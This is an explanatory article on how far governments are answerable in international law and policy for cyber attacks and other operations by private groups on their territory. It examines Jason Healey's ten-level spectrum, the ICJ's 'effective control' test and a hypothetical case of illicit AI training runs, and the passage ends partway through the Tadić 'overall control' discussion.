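# Degrees of state responsibility for non-state attacks and illicit operations

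## What it means to hold a government responsible for what others do

State responsibility for non-state attacks concerns how far a government is answerable for harm that private groups do to other countries from its territory. Suppose a gang breaks into a foreign hospital's computers, locks the patient records and demands a ransom. In one country, the local police trace the gang, seize its servers and send the evidence to the hospital's investigators. In another, a police officer warns the gang that foreigners are asking questions, and the gang removes its servers by morning. The hospital suffers the same damage in both cases, but the host government's conduct affects what the victim's government can fairly demand and how it may respond.

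Many cases lie in between. A police force may want to help but lack the skill. A ministry may know about the gang and find it convenient to do nothing, while an intelligence service may pass the gang a list of targets. Jason Healey's *Beyond Attribution* (2012), a paper for the Atlantic Council think tank, proposes a ten-level spectrum for grading such cases in cyber conflict, from state-prohibited to state-integrated. Higher levels, or rungs, on this kind of scale mean more direct state involvement.

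### "Who did it?" and "who is to blame?"

Healey criticised what he called "attribution fixation", the belief that analysts can say nothing about the country behind an attack until forensic specialists have identified the attacking machines. He thought that working upward from the machines rarely succeeded, because the internet makes anonymity easy. He argued that policymakers often find it more useful to know "who is to blame?" than "who did it?", and that they can assign blame from the top down, by holding nations responsible for major attacks that start on their territory or that their citizens conduct.

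In *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, Herbert Lin explains that an investigator can trace malicious activity to a machine, to the person who set it off, or to the adversary ultimately responsible. Which of these matters depends on what the decision-maker wants to do. An engineer who wants to block traffic needs to identify the machine, and a prosecutor needs to identify a person, but a foreign minister can often act without knowing the person's name.

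Healey's shortcut risks blaming the wrong state. Kastelic (2022), in *Non-Escalatory Attribution of International Cyber Incidents*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, says misattribution can result from assuming that a state is automatically responsible for any attack originating in its territory. Attackers route their traffic through hijacked computers in third countries, and some plant false clues to implicate others. A server's location therefore justifies questioning the government there, but is weak grounds for holding it responsible. Healey's pessimism about forensics is also dated. Ten years later, Kastelic noted a growing number of public attributions, though he still thought the technical obstacles serious and the cost of overcoming them too high for some states.

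The word "attribution" itself causes confusion, because it covers three activities. Chen, Coco and colleagues (2025), in *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law*, the work of a joint group of Chinese and European lawyers, keep them apart:

- Technical attribution is tracing an act to machines and people, from forensic evidence about its origin, methods and infrastructure.
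- Political attribution is publicly blaming a state for the act, often on the strength of intelligence or a strategic judgement.
- Legal attribution is treating the act in law as that state's own.

A government can do any one of these without the others. It may know which machines the attackers used but not whether they acted on an official's orders. It may publicly accuse a rival without having made a legal case. Chen and colleagues stress that such an accusation cannot by itself justify countermeasures, which are non-forcible acts that are lawful only in response to another state's prior wrong.

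Canada draws the same distinctions in its official statement, which is included in the collection of national positions kept by the CCDCOE, a cyber defence centre in Tallinn with ties to NATO. Canada adds that states have no obligation to publish the basis for an attribution, so outsiders often see little more than the accusation. When a newspaper reports that a government "attributed" an attack to another country, readers may be unable to tell whether officials traced a server, made a diplomatic decision or reached a legal conclusion.

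### Two ways for a state to be responsible

The general rules come from the articles on state responsibility adopted in 2001 by the International Law Commission, the UN body of legal experts that codifies international law. Under these articles, a state commits an internationally wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. According to the Commission's commentary, neither damage nor an intention to harm is generally required, though a particular obligation may make either relevant. Conduct includes failing to act. A state can therefore be responsible for a private group's attack either because the attack is attributable to it and breaches its obligations, or because its own failure to act does.

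A non-state attack can count as the state's own act, but this is the exception. As a general rule, only the conduct of a state's government organs, and of people acting under their direction, instigation or control, counts as its own. A person's nationality or residence is not enough. The International Law Commission draws the line this narrowly because responsibility should attach to what the state does as an organisation, and because private people who act on their own account are autonomous. How much direction or control is enough is contested and has its own case law, in which the leading test is "effective control" over the specific operation.

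A state can also be responsible for failing to prevent an attack or to pursue the culprits, even when the attack itself is not attributed to it. In 1923, assassins on Greek territory killed the chairman and several members of an international commission marking the border between Greece and Albania. Jurists advising the League of Nations concluded that a state is responsible for such a political crime against foreigners only if it neglected reasonable measures to prevent the crime and to pursue, arrest and try the criminal.

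Varga (2020), in *Establishing state responsibility in the absence of effective government*, points out that an omission by police or ministries usually raises no problem of attribution, since those bodies plainly belong to the state. When a victim state bases its claim on such an omission, the two governments argue instead about what the host government had to do and whether it could have done anything. The victim must show that the host government owed it some effort and failed to make that effort, but need not prove that a minister secretly gave the attackers orders.

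Both kinds of responsibility appear in one case, *Diplomatic and Consular Staff* (1980), in which the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, ruled on the seizure of the United States embassy in Tehran. On 4 November 1979, militants overran the embassy over about three hours and took its staff hostage. No police officer, soldier or official tried to stop them.

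The judges declined to treat the attack as Iran's own act because they lacked sufficient proof that any competent organ of the state had assigned the militants this specific operation. Ayatollah Khomeini, the country's religious leader, had called on students three days earlier to expand their attacks against the United States and Israel, but the judges thought it would go too far to read a general appeal as an authorisation to invade the embassy. He reportedly telephoned the militants that evening to congratulate them, but this did not turn an attack that had begun independently into an act of the state.

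Iran was still responsible for failing to protect the embassy. Treaties on diplomatic and consular relations obliged it to take appropriate steps to do so. The judges found that the authorities knew of this duty, knew from the embassy's calls for help that action was urgent, and had the means to act, but completely failed to do so. Three other incidents supported the finding that they had the means. When attackers captured the same embassy in February 1979, a government detachment of Revolutionary Guards arrived promptly and freed the ambassador. On 1 November, police protected the building from a large crowd. Two days after the embassy was seized that month, militants invaded the Iraqi consulate in Kermanshah, but Khomeini told them to leave and the authorities quickly secured their withdrawal.

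On 5 November the foreign minister announced that the government endorsed the students' action. On 17 November Khomeini decreed that the hostages would stay until the United States handed over the former Shah and his property. In the judges' view, this approval and the decision to prolong the occupation turned the continuing detention into an act of the Iranian state and the militants into its agents. The judges called the resulting breaches even more serious than the earlier failure to protect. The militants' legal status had changed within two weeks, although little had changed on the ground. A rung therefore describes a government's relation to a particular operation at a particular time, and a government can move from one rung to another while the operation is under way.

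The embassy was an unusually easy case for proving a failure to act, because a treaty set out the duty, the victims were telephoning for help, and the location was well known. None of this is true of a ransomware gang using rented servers. The duty that applies there is broader and less precise. In 1949 the same court held that every state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to other states' rights. States have also accepted a similar norm for cyberspace in UN talks, and CSIS's *Creating Accountability for Global Cyber Norms* treats it as vital because it bases a state's responsibility on its jurisdiction over its territory, or on its failure to exercise that jurisdiction. This broader duty is far less settled than the duty to protect embassies, both in what it requires in practice and in how much a government must know before it applies.

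### Host states, proxies and safe havens

A host state is a state from whose territory a private group operates. The term does not imply guilt. Both countries in the opening example are host states, including the one with the helpful police. One operation can have several host states if its organisers are in one country and their servers are in another.

A proxy is a non-state group that acts for a state or with its support. (Discussions of cyber attacks often also use the word for a relay server that hides a user's address.) Chen and colleagues extend the term to militias that a state merely tolerates. The narrower meaning is more useful for grading governments, since supporting a group and tolerating it should be graded differently. A gang that no official has ever helped is not a proxy, even if officials approve of its choice of victims.

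A safe haven is territory where a group can operate without serious risk that anyone will stop it. The term applies whatever the cause. A haven can arise because the police have lost control of a province, because a local commander takes bribes, or because the national government has decided that the group is useful.

Lawyers and diplomats sort these causes with the phrase "unable or unwilling", which separates host states that cannot stop an operation from those that choose not to. The distinction matters in law because, as Varga explains, duties to prevent harm are duties of effort. A state must take the measures available to it, but it is not in breach merely because an attack occurred. Varga argues that a weak state still has this duty to the extent of its capability, even over territory that its government no longer controls.

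Governments do not always fit into just one of the categories "unwilling" and "unable." If a state has declined for years to train a cybercrime unit, its inability to act now is partly the result of its earlier unwillingness. A justice ministry may want arrests that the local police will never make because the gang pays them. Willingness can also depend on the victim, as the Iraqi consulate's quick recovery suggests. Outsiders trying to tell inability from unwillingness therefore learn more from how the same authorities handle comparable cases than from how they explain the present one.

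### AI training as a hypothetical case

Nearly all experience with these questions comes from political violence, cyber attacks and organised crime. The same questions would arise if countries agreed to limit the training of powerful AI systems and somebody in another state broke the limit.

Training a large AI model means running an enormous number of calculations that gradually adjust the model's internal values until it performs well. This takes thousands of specialised chips, enough electricity to run and cool them, and usually weeks or months of continuous work. The size of a run can be measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations performed. Because chips differ in speed, analysts often convert a mixed stock into H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing capacity of an H100, a data-centre chip made by Nvidia. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at the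 precision common in training. Running 10,000 of them for thirty days at 40 per cent of that speed would complete about 10²⁵ FLOP. At 700 watts each, the chips alone would draw up to about seven megawatts, roughly the average consumption of several thousand homes.

No international agreement in force limits such training. Limits exist only in proposals, such as a draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation in California. "Illicit AI training", meaning training that breaks a limit set by an international agreement, is therefore a hypothetical category. If a government ran a huge training project itself, the project would clearly be the state's own act, which meets one of the Commission's two conditions. It would not meet the other by breaching an international cap, because no state has accepted one. A company that smuggles chips for a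 project may break national export laws, but that is a different offence.

If such a limit came into force, a government that discovered a secret training run abroad would face the same questions as one whose hospitals a foreign gang had attacked. Both would need to determine how responsible the host state is, what evidence supports that judgment, and what other states may do in response. Kastelic's warning about misattribution applies fully to the last question, since even a lawful but unfriendly measure, such as expelling diplomats, can damage relations with a government that had no part in the act.

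## The ten-level spectrum and other scales of state involvement

Healey (2011) first set out the ten levels in *The Spectrum of National Responsibility for Cyberattacks*, an article for the *Brown Journal of World Affairs*. His Atlantic Council paper presented them to policymakers early the next year. He compared a riot with a cyber attack to explain why governments need such a scale.

In May 1999, during the Kosovo war, NATO aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and crowds in Beijing responded by throwing stones at the US embassy. As Healey points out, American officials did not need to find out who threw each stone. They could hold the Chinese government to account because it was responsible for protecting the embassy.

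His contrasting case is Estonia. In 2007 the Estonian government moved a Soviet-era statue out of the centre of Tallinn despite Russian warnings. Attackers then flooded Estonian websites with traffic from many computers at once, a technique called distributed denial of service. *Projecting Power* (Mannan, 2020) recounts that Estonians lost access to newspapers, bank accounts and government sites. Investigators traced the traffic to 178 countries, and prosecutors secured one conviction, of a student living in Estonia. Healey sees this as the result of attribution fixation. Investigators identified many machines, but Estonian ministers could not tell from the forensic work whether Moscow was behind the attack or could have stopped it.

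The analogy is limited because attackers can hijack machines in other countries, as Kastelic warned. If territory alone made a government responsible, Estonia could have held 178 governments responsible. Suspicion fell on Russia because of its quarrel with Estonia over the statue, which is weak evidence. Canfil (2016), in *Honing Cyber Attribution*, warns that reasoning from motive produces false positives because so many actors in cyberspace have one. He would first identify the states with both the capacity and the incentive to use private hackers, and consider motive only among those.

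### The ten rungs

On Healey's scale, even a government at the bottom bears slight responsibility, because insecure computers on its territory took part in the attack, while a government at the top plans and runs the attack itself. The third column below summarises his definitions, and the fourth lists illustrative signs.

| Rung | Name | What the government does | What an outsider might see |
|---|---|---|---|
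| 1 | State-prohibited | Helps to stop the attack, which may start on its territory or only pass through its networks | Police seize the servers and share the records within days |
| 2 | State-prohibited-but-inadequate | Cooperates but cannot stop the attack, for lack of laws, procedures, technical tools or the political will to use them | Officials answer every request, but no statute lets them seize a server |
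| 3 | State-ignored | Knows of the attack and, as a matter of policy, takes no official action | Requests go unanswered, while the same police solve thefts from local banks |
| 4 | State-encouraged | Leaves the attack to private groups but encourages them as a matter of policy | Editorials in the state press praise the attackers |
| 5 | State-shaped | Leaves control with private groups but gives them some support | A sympathetic officer lends the hackers a tool |
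| 6 | State-coordinated | Coordinates private attackers, for instance by "suggesting" targets or timing | Several separate groups switch to the same target within an hour of a diplomatic incident |
| 7 | State-ordered | Directs private proxies to attack on its behalf | Messages from an intelligence officer assign a target and promise payment |
| 8 | State-rogue-conducted | Has lost control of part of its own cyber forces, which attack without the leadership's knowledge or approval | The attack comes from a military network, and senior officers shut it down when they learn of it |
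| 9 | State-executed | Attacks with cyber forces under its direct control | Investigators link the tools and the operators to a known military unit |
| 10 | State-integrated | Attacks with private groups and its own forces under common command | Soldiers, contractors and volunteers work from one target list |

Healey also has a coarser version, in which a government ignores, abets or conducts an attack. Rung 3 is ignoring, rungs 4 to 6 are abetting, and rungs 7 to 10 are conducting, where the attack is the government's own project or at least the work of its own personnel. Rungs 1 and 2 fit none of these categories because the government opposes the attack. In the first days of a crisis, the evidence may support only the coarser version. An official who cannot tell a shaped attack from a coordinated one may still have good grounds to say that the host government is helping.

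The two most important boundaries are between rungs 2 and 3, where the government stops trying to prevent attacks, and between rungs 6 and 7, where control over the operation passes from the attackers to the government. A mistake about either changes the kind of dispute two governments are having, but confusing rungs 9 and 10 changes little because the government is in command at both.

### A telephone call between presidents

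Healey shows how the scale would work by imagining a telephone call between the presidents of the United States and Russia during an attack. The American president can say that the attack is coming from Russian networks and ask for help in stopping it, without having to prove that his counterpart ordered it. If the Russian president cooperates, Washington can presume a low rung, either 1 if the help works or 2 if it is sincere but fails. If he refuses, Washington can presume that Russia is at least ignoring the attack and start to consider the coercive options that Healey lists.

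Healey's spectrum has no level for a government that has not noticed an attack. Levels 1 and 2 describe governments that cooperate, and level 3 describes one that knows about the attack and does nothing. A host government may therefore fit none of these levels before the call. Afterwards, it can no longer claim ignorance, and what it does next is evidence of where it belongs on the spectrum.

Promises of help are imperfect evidence because they are easy to make. Canfil describes a state whose private hackers are both skilled and sympathetic to its aims. Such a state need only refrain from prosecuting or extraditing them, and it may be able to pledge cooperation while claiming that it cannot find the culprits. A state that promises help may therefore still be at rung 3. Arrests and seized servers are better grounds than assurances for lowering the presumed rung.

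A refusal is ambiguous too. The Russian president might think the American evidence is thin, fear that cooperation would expose sensitive networks, or be unwilling to help a rival with anything. Even if the attack traffic stops within the hour, the reason is unclear, since the police may have been efficient or an officer may have told his own hackers to stand down.

The call is most useful near the bottom of the scale, where the question is whether a government will help. It does little to distinguish level 4 from level 7, because a president who praised the attackers and one who hired them would probably give the same denial.

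### Pitfalls that Healey names

Healey saw that governments could use his principle to suppress speech. If every state must stop attacks that leave its territory, a government that regards a dissident website as an attack can demand that the host country close it. This is a practical worry because governments disagree about what cybersecurity means. Weber (2018), in *States and Their Proxies in Cyber Operations*, explains that NATO countries see it as protection against destructive attacks and spying, while Russia and China see it as control over information, including content that could threaten stability at home.

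On that view, an American refusal to take down an exile newspaper's site would put the United States on rung 3, and a federal grant to the newspaper would put it on rung 5. The United States would reply that the newspaper is exercising a right. Mannan notes that liberal democracies appeal to Article 19 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which protects the freedom to impart information "regardless of frontiers". Healey's rungs cannot settle this argument because they grade a government's part in an attack, and the two sides would first have to agree that an attack had occurred.

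Another pitfall is that the United States was itself a top source of attacks, as Healey acknowledged. Any foreign leader could make the same call to Washington and draw the same conclusions from a slow reply. American officials could hardly blame their own refusals on workload if they insisted that other governments' refusals implied complicity.

The United States has been in a similar position over political violence. Byman (2005) reports in *Passive Sponsors of Terrorism* that the Irish Republican Army (IRA) acquired most of its arms from the United States for almost two decades. American law strongly protected political activity, and many Irish-Americans sympathised with the IRA's aims. The US government cracked down on the more blatant activities only after Britain pressed it repeatedly. A democracy with capable police and a close alliance with the victim can therefore remain at roughly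 rung 3 for years.

In a follow-up paper, *When 'Not My Problem' Isn't Enough*, Healey (2012) argues that states which want to stay neutral in a cyber conflict should come under political pressure to take reasonable steps against attacks crossing their networks, whether or not a treaty obliges them to. He suggests that such a state's responsibility depends on the attack's severity, obviousness, "stoppability" and duration. A country that carries a conspicuous flood of traffic against hospitals for a week, and could block it, bears much more responsibility than one whose cables carry a faint signal for ten minutes. These factors improve the ten-level scale, which does not by itself distinguish minor attacks from catastrophic ones.

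### Weak points in the ladder

The most consequential flaw is in Healey's definition of rung 2. He writes that a country may be unable to stop an attack because it lacks laws, procedures, technical tools or the "political will to use them". But a government that has the tools and lacks the will to use them is unwilling, which is what defines rung 3. Rung 2 therefore includes both unable and unwilling host states, although the scale depends on placing them on separate rungs.

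Before September 2001, according to Byman, Saudi Arabia had no system of financial regulation and did not oversee its charities, some of whose money reached terrorists. Because the kingdom did not tax its citizens, it often lacked the basic data that financial controls require. The incapacity was real, but the problems had long been known, and the royal family had made few efforts to fix them. Saudi policy changed under American pressure after September 2001, and changed far more after attacks inside the kingdom killed 34 people in May 2003. The government then tightened its rules on money transfers and foreign donations, and published the names and photographs of wanted men.

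The Saudi government belongs on rung 2 if judged on what it could do in any given week of 2000, but on rung 3 if judged on the capabilities it had chosen not to build over the preceding decades. In a later paper, Byman compares Yemen, whose inaction he considers wilful, with Jordan, where terrorist cells operated despite a fierce campaign against them. He notes that outsiders can find it hard to tell such cases apart because a government that lets a group operate can always claim ignorance or incapacity. Analysts could fix Healey's definition by moving "political will" to rung 3 and keeping rung 2 for governments that are visibly trying to acquire the capabilities they lack.

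The order of rungs 7 and 8 is also odd. On rung 7, a leader has decided to attack another country and has hired or instructed others to do it. On rung 8, officers attack without the leadership's knowledge or approval, and Healey allows that the leaders may stop them on finding out. The rogue attack still ranks higher because the rungs follow the attackers' closeness to the state, and soldiers are closer than hired hackers. The law of attribution also tends to give weight to this closeness. But Healey built the scale to help policymakers decide who is to blame, and a leader who orders an attack is more to blame than one who loses control of a unit. A minister who took rung 8 to be worse than rung 7 would respond more harshly to the less culpable government.

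Rung 8 is also unstable, because a unit is no longer rogue in any useful sense once the leaders learn of its attack and let it continue.

The definitions in the middle of the scale overlap. Healey's example of rung 5 support includes informal coordination between like-minded officials and the attackers. On rung 6, the government coordinates the attackers by suggesting targets, timing or other details. An officer's casual remark to an attacker that a certain ministry has poor security fits both definitions. If the attacker is a criminal whose freedom depends on the officer's goodwill, the remark may work as an order, which is rung 7.

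A similar problem arises lower on the scale. Healey says that a government on rung 3 may even tip off the attackers so that they avoid detection. For a gang about to lose its servers, such a warning is practical help and more valuable than friendly editorials. Healey's wording allows a police force that warns a gang as a matter of policy to stay on rung 3, even though its actions are closer to rung 5.

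A more general problem is that the scale compresses several factors into a single number. Capacity separates rung 1 from rung 2, willingness separates rung 2 from rung 3, and open approval separates rung 3 from rung 4. Higher rungs differ in material support, then control, then whether the attackers work for the state. Two governments can therefore get their numbers for unrelated reasons.

A country whose excellent police ignore a gang that robs foreign banks is at level 3 of the spectrum. A country with feeble police, whose deputy intelligence chief secretly gives target lists to a similar gang, is at level 6. But a victim state that wants the robberies to end has more to gain from pressing the first country, because its government could close down the gang tomorrow, while the second government might be unable to do so even if its president sincerely wanted to.

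The ten levels are therefore at most a ranking, and their order is disputed. The gap between levels 2 and 3 cannot be compared with the gap between levels 8 and 9, so averaging a country's scores over several attacks would produce a meaningless figure. An analyst with room for a paragraph should record separately what the government could do, what it knew, what it wanted and how much control it had.

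A state can also be on a low rung because it is limiting its risk of exposure. Canfil argues that a state's help makes its hackers more effective but also makes its own exposure more likely, so a calculating government will give no more help than the job requires. It can leave skilled, sympathetic hackers alone, but it has to bribe or threaten skilled hackers who are hostile to its policies, which leaves more evidence for investigators to find. Against a well-defended target, private hackers may need so much help that the government does better to use its own people. On this account, rung 3 may describe a government that gets everything it wants from an attack without doing anything. Canfil derives this from a formal model of a rational government's incentives, so it cannot establish what any particular government did.

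### How other scales divide the same ground

Byman's work on terrorism concentrates on the lower part of the scale. He distinguishes active sponsors, which deliberately give a terrorist group arms, money, training or sanctuary, from passive sponsors, which knowingly let a group raise money, recruit or shelter on their territory but give it no direct aid. A passive sponsor has the capacity to stop this activity "or has chosen not to develop this capacity". Byman excludes governments that want to act but lack the means, those that try and fail, such as Spain with the Basque separatists, and those that do not know, such as Indonesia with al-Qaeda before 2001.

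Byman's category covers rung 3 and the part of rung 2 that Healey attributes to a lack of political will. It is the better definition for a host state that pleads weakness, because it makes the history of that weakness relevant. It is also hard to apply, because few governments announce a decision not to build a police unit. Byman therefore infers the choice from how long the problem had been known and how quickly the government moved once it felt threatened itself. That inference works well for Saudi Arabia, where the change after May 2003 was dramatic. Pakistan is harder to place because it was both unable and unwilling to act. Its government had limited influence in the border regions where al-Qaeda operated, but it also found al-Qaeda useful, since the group trained and paid fighters for the struggle with India over Kashmir.

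Byman also explains why governments tolerate a group. They see little danger to themselves, the group's cause is popular at home, and foreign governments do not penalize them much for it. Healey's levels describe a government's position without explaining it, so they offer little help in predicting whether it will change. Byman finds that toleration declined in all three of his cases as it became more damaging to the government or public sympathy faded. Foreign pressure can also backfire, since a regime that fears its own public more than foreign penalties may start to help the group openly.

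Maurer's *Cyber Mercenaries* (2018) divides governments' relations with hackers into delegation, orchestration and sanctioning. His chapter titles describe hackers as on a tight leash under delegation, on a loose leash under orchestration, and "on the loose" under sanctioning. By sanctioning he means condoning rather than penalizing. He uses "proxy" in the broad sense that includes groups a government merely tolerates.

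In delegation, the state assigns a task to an agent and keeps the agent under effective control. Maurer's model case is the United States, where the military's Cyber Command screens its contractors, requires employees on such work to be citizens with top secret clearance, and does not let them work remotely. In orchestration, which is looser, the state gives money, intelligence or logistical help to a group that already shares its aims. Iran's Revolutionary Guards did this when they took on hackers who had previously acted on their own. Hackers working for the Guards gained access to a dam about twenty miles from New York City. In sanctioning, the state gives no active support but knowingly tolerates the activity. Maurer's main example is Russia, where he says the authorities do not mind what hackers do as long as the victims are abroad.

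In Maurer's scheme, sanctioning corresponds to rung 3, orchestration to rungs 5 and 6, and delegation to rung 7. Rung 4 falls on the boundary between sanctioning and orchestration, because Mannan describes orchestration as involving both "ideational and material support", and public praise provides only ideational support. Rungs 8 and 9 fall outside the scheme because a state that uses its own forces has no intermediary.

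Weber questions the line between delegation and orchestration. Maurer treats delegation as a businesslike arrangement and orchestration as dependent on shared beliefs. But requiring contractors to be citizens with security clearances also selects for loyalty, so both involve shared beliefs. If Weber is right, the two differ only in how much control the state has, which is also the difference between Healey's rungs 6 and 7.

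Maurer and Healey also differ over whether tighter or looser control of private hackers is better. On Healey's scale, a government that tightens its control bears more responsibility for what the hackers do. Maurer recommends tight control because closely controlled hackers are less likely to start something their government did not intend. He says China has moved this way over three decades, from sanctioning under Jiang Zemin to orchestration under Hu Jintao and then towards delegation under Xi Jinping. On Healey's scale, this would be a rise from about level 3 to level 7. A victim of Chinese hacking would have more reason to blame Beijing at the end of that period than at the start, but would also have someone to negotiate with who could stop the attacks.

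*Dark Covenant*, a report by the security company Recorded Future on Russian intelligence services and cybercriminals, uses the available evidence to sort their ties into direct links, indirect affiliations and tacit agreement. These categories describe relationships between people, while Healey grades a government's part in an attack, so they don't correspond neatly to high, middle and low rungs on his spectrum. If an intelligence officer recruited a criminal years ago but had nothing to do with the criminal's latest robbery, the link is direct, but the robbery may belong on rung 3. Tacit agreement comes closest to a single rung, since the company infers it when a state could shut down the criminals' resources but doesn't meaningfully punish them. That inference depends on whether the state really has that capacity, and Recorded Future has a commercial interest in finding connections because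 it sells intelligence on such threats.

The table sets these categories against Healey's rungs. The matches follow from the definitions, and none of the authors drew them.

| Healey's rungs | Byman | Maurer | Recorded Future |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (prohibited) | Not a sponsor | Not a proxy relationship | No link implied |
| 2 (prohibited but inadequate) | Not a sponsor if it is trying; passive if it chose to stay weak | Not a proxy relationship, unless the state knowingly lets the attack happen and gains from it | No link implied, though inaction can resemble tacit agreement |
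| 3 (ignored) | Passive sponsor | Sanctioning | Tacit agreement |
| 4 (encouraged) | Between passive and active | Between sanctioning and orchestration | Tacit agreement at least |
| 5–6 (shaped, coordinated) | Active sponsor | Orchestration | Indirect affiliation or direct link |
| 7 (ordered) | Active sponsor | Delegation | Direct link |
| 8–9 (rogue-conducted, executed) | Outside the scheme | Outside the scheme | Outside the scheme |
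| 10 (integrated) | Active sponsor of the private members | Delegation to the private members | Direct link |

The schemes agree most on level 3, since all of them have a category for a government that knows about a group and leaves it alone. They agree least on level 4, where the government has said something but done nothing an investigator could trace.

A March 2026 paper from Chatham House, a London research institute, builds on Maurer but questions whether the categories form a line. It classifies the groups that serve Russian interests in cyberspace, from hackers commissioned by intelligence services to commercial firms, such as hosting providers, with no direct tie to the state. It places politically motivated hackers, who mostly direct themselves, in the middle because their attacks have tended to suit the Russian state and state-linked media have publicised them. On Healey's scale,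 that publicity would count towards rung 4, but the benefit to the state would not count, since a government can benefit from an attack it did nothing to bring about. Chatham House also finds that some groups hold several positions at once. In the same month, a gang may run ransomware for profit and disrupt a foreign ministry for political reasons. If only the disruption serves the state, assigning the gang a single rung would misclassify one of the operations.

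Healey's vocabulary was slow to spread. *Spectrum of State Responsibility*, a November 2012 post on the security blog TaoSecurity, recommended his chart as a starting point for debates about attribution but added that nobody seemed to be using the terms. *Assessing Irresponsibility in Cyber Operations* (2025), a study by the European technology policy think tank Interface, does use them, defining "state-backed" operations as everything from state-encouraged to state-integrated (levels 4 to 10).

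This cutoff is convenient, but it inherits the scale's flaws. It counts an attack as "state-backed" if a government only applauded it, or if a rogue unit carried it out against the leadership's wishes. It leaves out an attack whose perpetrators the government knowingly protected by doing nothing. Whether the 2007 attack on Estonia counts depends on whose reading is used. Maurer treats it as sanctioning, because the Russian government consciously overlooked what a pro-Russian youth movement was doing. Weber's review of Maurer's book groups it with cases of "Blitz Orchestration", in which Moscow quickly mobilises patriotic hackers, although the book's headings reserve that label for the 2008 war in Georgia. The attack was state-backed in Interface's sense on Weber's reading, but not on Maurer's, which puts it on rung 3.

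## When private conduct counts in law as the state's own

Interface's label "state-backed" covers everything from official praise to joint command, but it has no legal effect. Under the law of state responsibility, an attack is either a state's own act or not. The tests are in Articles 4 to 11 of the International Law Commission's 2001 articles, which Chen and colleagues regard as customary law, binding on states without a treaty. Unless states have agreed on a special rule, conduct that fits none of these articles remains private.

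### Officials, contractors and disobedient officers

Under Article 4, whatever a state organ does in its official role is an act of the state. Organs include courts, parliaments and armies, and officials of every rank from village constable to minister. A government cannot avoid responsibility for a body by declaring it independent in domestic law. International courts also apply the rule to a group with no official status if it depends completely on the state and is in reality its instrument. Lawyers call such a group a de facto organ. This test is very hard to meet, but when a group meets it, the state is responsible for everything the group does in that role, as it would be for its army.

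Article 5 covers private bodies that the law of a state empowers to exercise some governmental authority. The International Law Commission gives the example of a railway company with police powers. An arrest by the company's guards is an act of the state, but a ticket sale by its clerks is not. The legal mandate is enough, so there is no need to prove that a ministry controlled the arrest. The same applies to an internet provider that the law requires to carry out surveillance. A criminal gang that an officer quietly hires has no such mandate, so its conduct is tested under Article 8.

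State ownership of a company does not by itself make the company's conduct the state's own. The Commission cites a case in which a state-owned oil company had seized private property. Because there was no proof that the state had used its ownership to direct the seizure, the company's conduct was not attributed to the state.

Article 7 covers officers who exceed their orders. In the *Caire* case (1929), two Mexican officers tried to extort money from a French national, failed, took him to the local barracks and shot him. A claims commission held Mexico responsible, even assuming that the officers' superiors had issued a countermanding order, because the two men had acted under cover of their status as officers and used means that this status gave them. Spain had justified such a rule in 1898 on the ground that a foreign government usually has no practical way of proving whether an agent acted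 on orders.

The rule does not cover purely private conduct, but such conduct is hard to identify when the actor is a state hacker. Chen and colleagues say that an official who uses cyber infrastructure to commit crimes exclusively for private gain acts in a personal capacity. Yet Caire's killers also wanted money for themselves, and the Commission considers an official's improper motives irrelevant if he appears to act with authority. That test is difficult to apply to a hacker, who normally hides his authority, whereas an officer in uniform shows it to his victim. If a military hacker robs a bank at night with the tools he uses by day, his tools are a reason to attribute the robbery to the state, but his motive is a reason not to. The Commission suggests that the problem may disappear if the robberies are frequent, since the state then knew or ought to have known of them and should have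 taken steps.

### The contras and "effective control"

Most arguments about proxies concern Article 8, which treats private conduct as the state's own if the people involved were in fact acting on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control, in carrying out that conduct. Any one of the three is enough. The simplest case is instructions, such as when a government recruits private people and sends them to a neighbouring country as "volunteers". Control is a harder case, and the leading authority on it is the ICJ's judgment in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986).

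The contras were rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing Sandinista government with American support. Nicaragua argued that the United States was responsible for all their conduct, including their breaches of humanitarian law, which protects people in war. The judges considered two ways this could be true.

The contras' abuses would have been attributable to the United States if the contras had been so dependent on the United States, and so fully under its control, that they amounted to one of its organs. The judges acknowledged the "heavy subsidies and other support" but saw no clear evidence that the United States had exercised the necessary control "in all fields". The abuses would also have been attributable if the United States had controlled the particular operations in which they took place. The judges held that even a decisive part in financing, organising, training, supplying and equipping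 the contras was not enough to establish this, nor was helping to select their targets and plan the whole of their operation.

In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the International Court of Justice reasoned that the contras could well have committed the abuses without American control. A fighter armed, paid and trained by a foreign state can still murder a prisoner on his own initiative. Nicaragua therefore had to prove that the United States had effective control of the military or paramilitary operations during which the abuses occurred.

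The United States still lost much of the case, because its help to the contras was itself unlawful. Schmitt and Watts (2016) explain in *Beyond State-Centrism* that the court treated arming and training the rebels as a use of force, and financing them as prohibited intervention in Nicaragua's affairs. A state can be responsible for supporting a group without being responsible for what the group did. By the same reasoning, Schmitt and Watts think that a state that gives insurgents malware and trains them to use it against another country commits a prohibited intervention, whoever carries out the attack.

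On one reading, a state has effective control over a group's cyber operations when it decides which specific operations the group will conduct and can approve or forbid them. Giving the group malware for general use is not enough under this reading. Chen and colleagues describe a stricter standard, under which the state must control the operation from start to finish and be able to thwart it. In their example, a state secretly contracts a software company to plant malicious code in a widely used program, oversees production and ensures that the program reaches the intended targets.

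Lawyers disagree about whether a state is responsible when a group it controls disobeys its instructions. According to Schmitt and Watts, a state with effective control of a hacker group is not responsible for attacks on targets it told the group to leave alone. The International Law Commission says the state is responsible, because the group was under its control even if it ignored particular instructions. The Commission is more lenient towards a state that merely gave lawful instructions. In that case, responsibility depends on whether the unlawful act was incidental to the mission or clearly went beyond it.

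*State Responsibility and Attribution of Cyber Intrusions After Tallinn 2.0*, an essay in the *Texas Law Review*, describes a case in which hackers clearly exceed their mission. A state tells them to put malware into one country's government networks, and they use it against a third country instead. But where the state actually runs the operation, the Commission's view is more persuasive, because otherwise a government could protect itself by issuing prohibitions it never meant to enforce.

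### "Overall control" and the court's reply

In 1999 the Appeals Chamber of the UN's criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia proposed an easier test in the case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb. Some of the charges required an international armed conflict, so the judges had to decide whether the Bosnian Serb forces had been fighting on behalf of the government in Belgrade. They saw no reason why international law should require a high threshold of control in every case.

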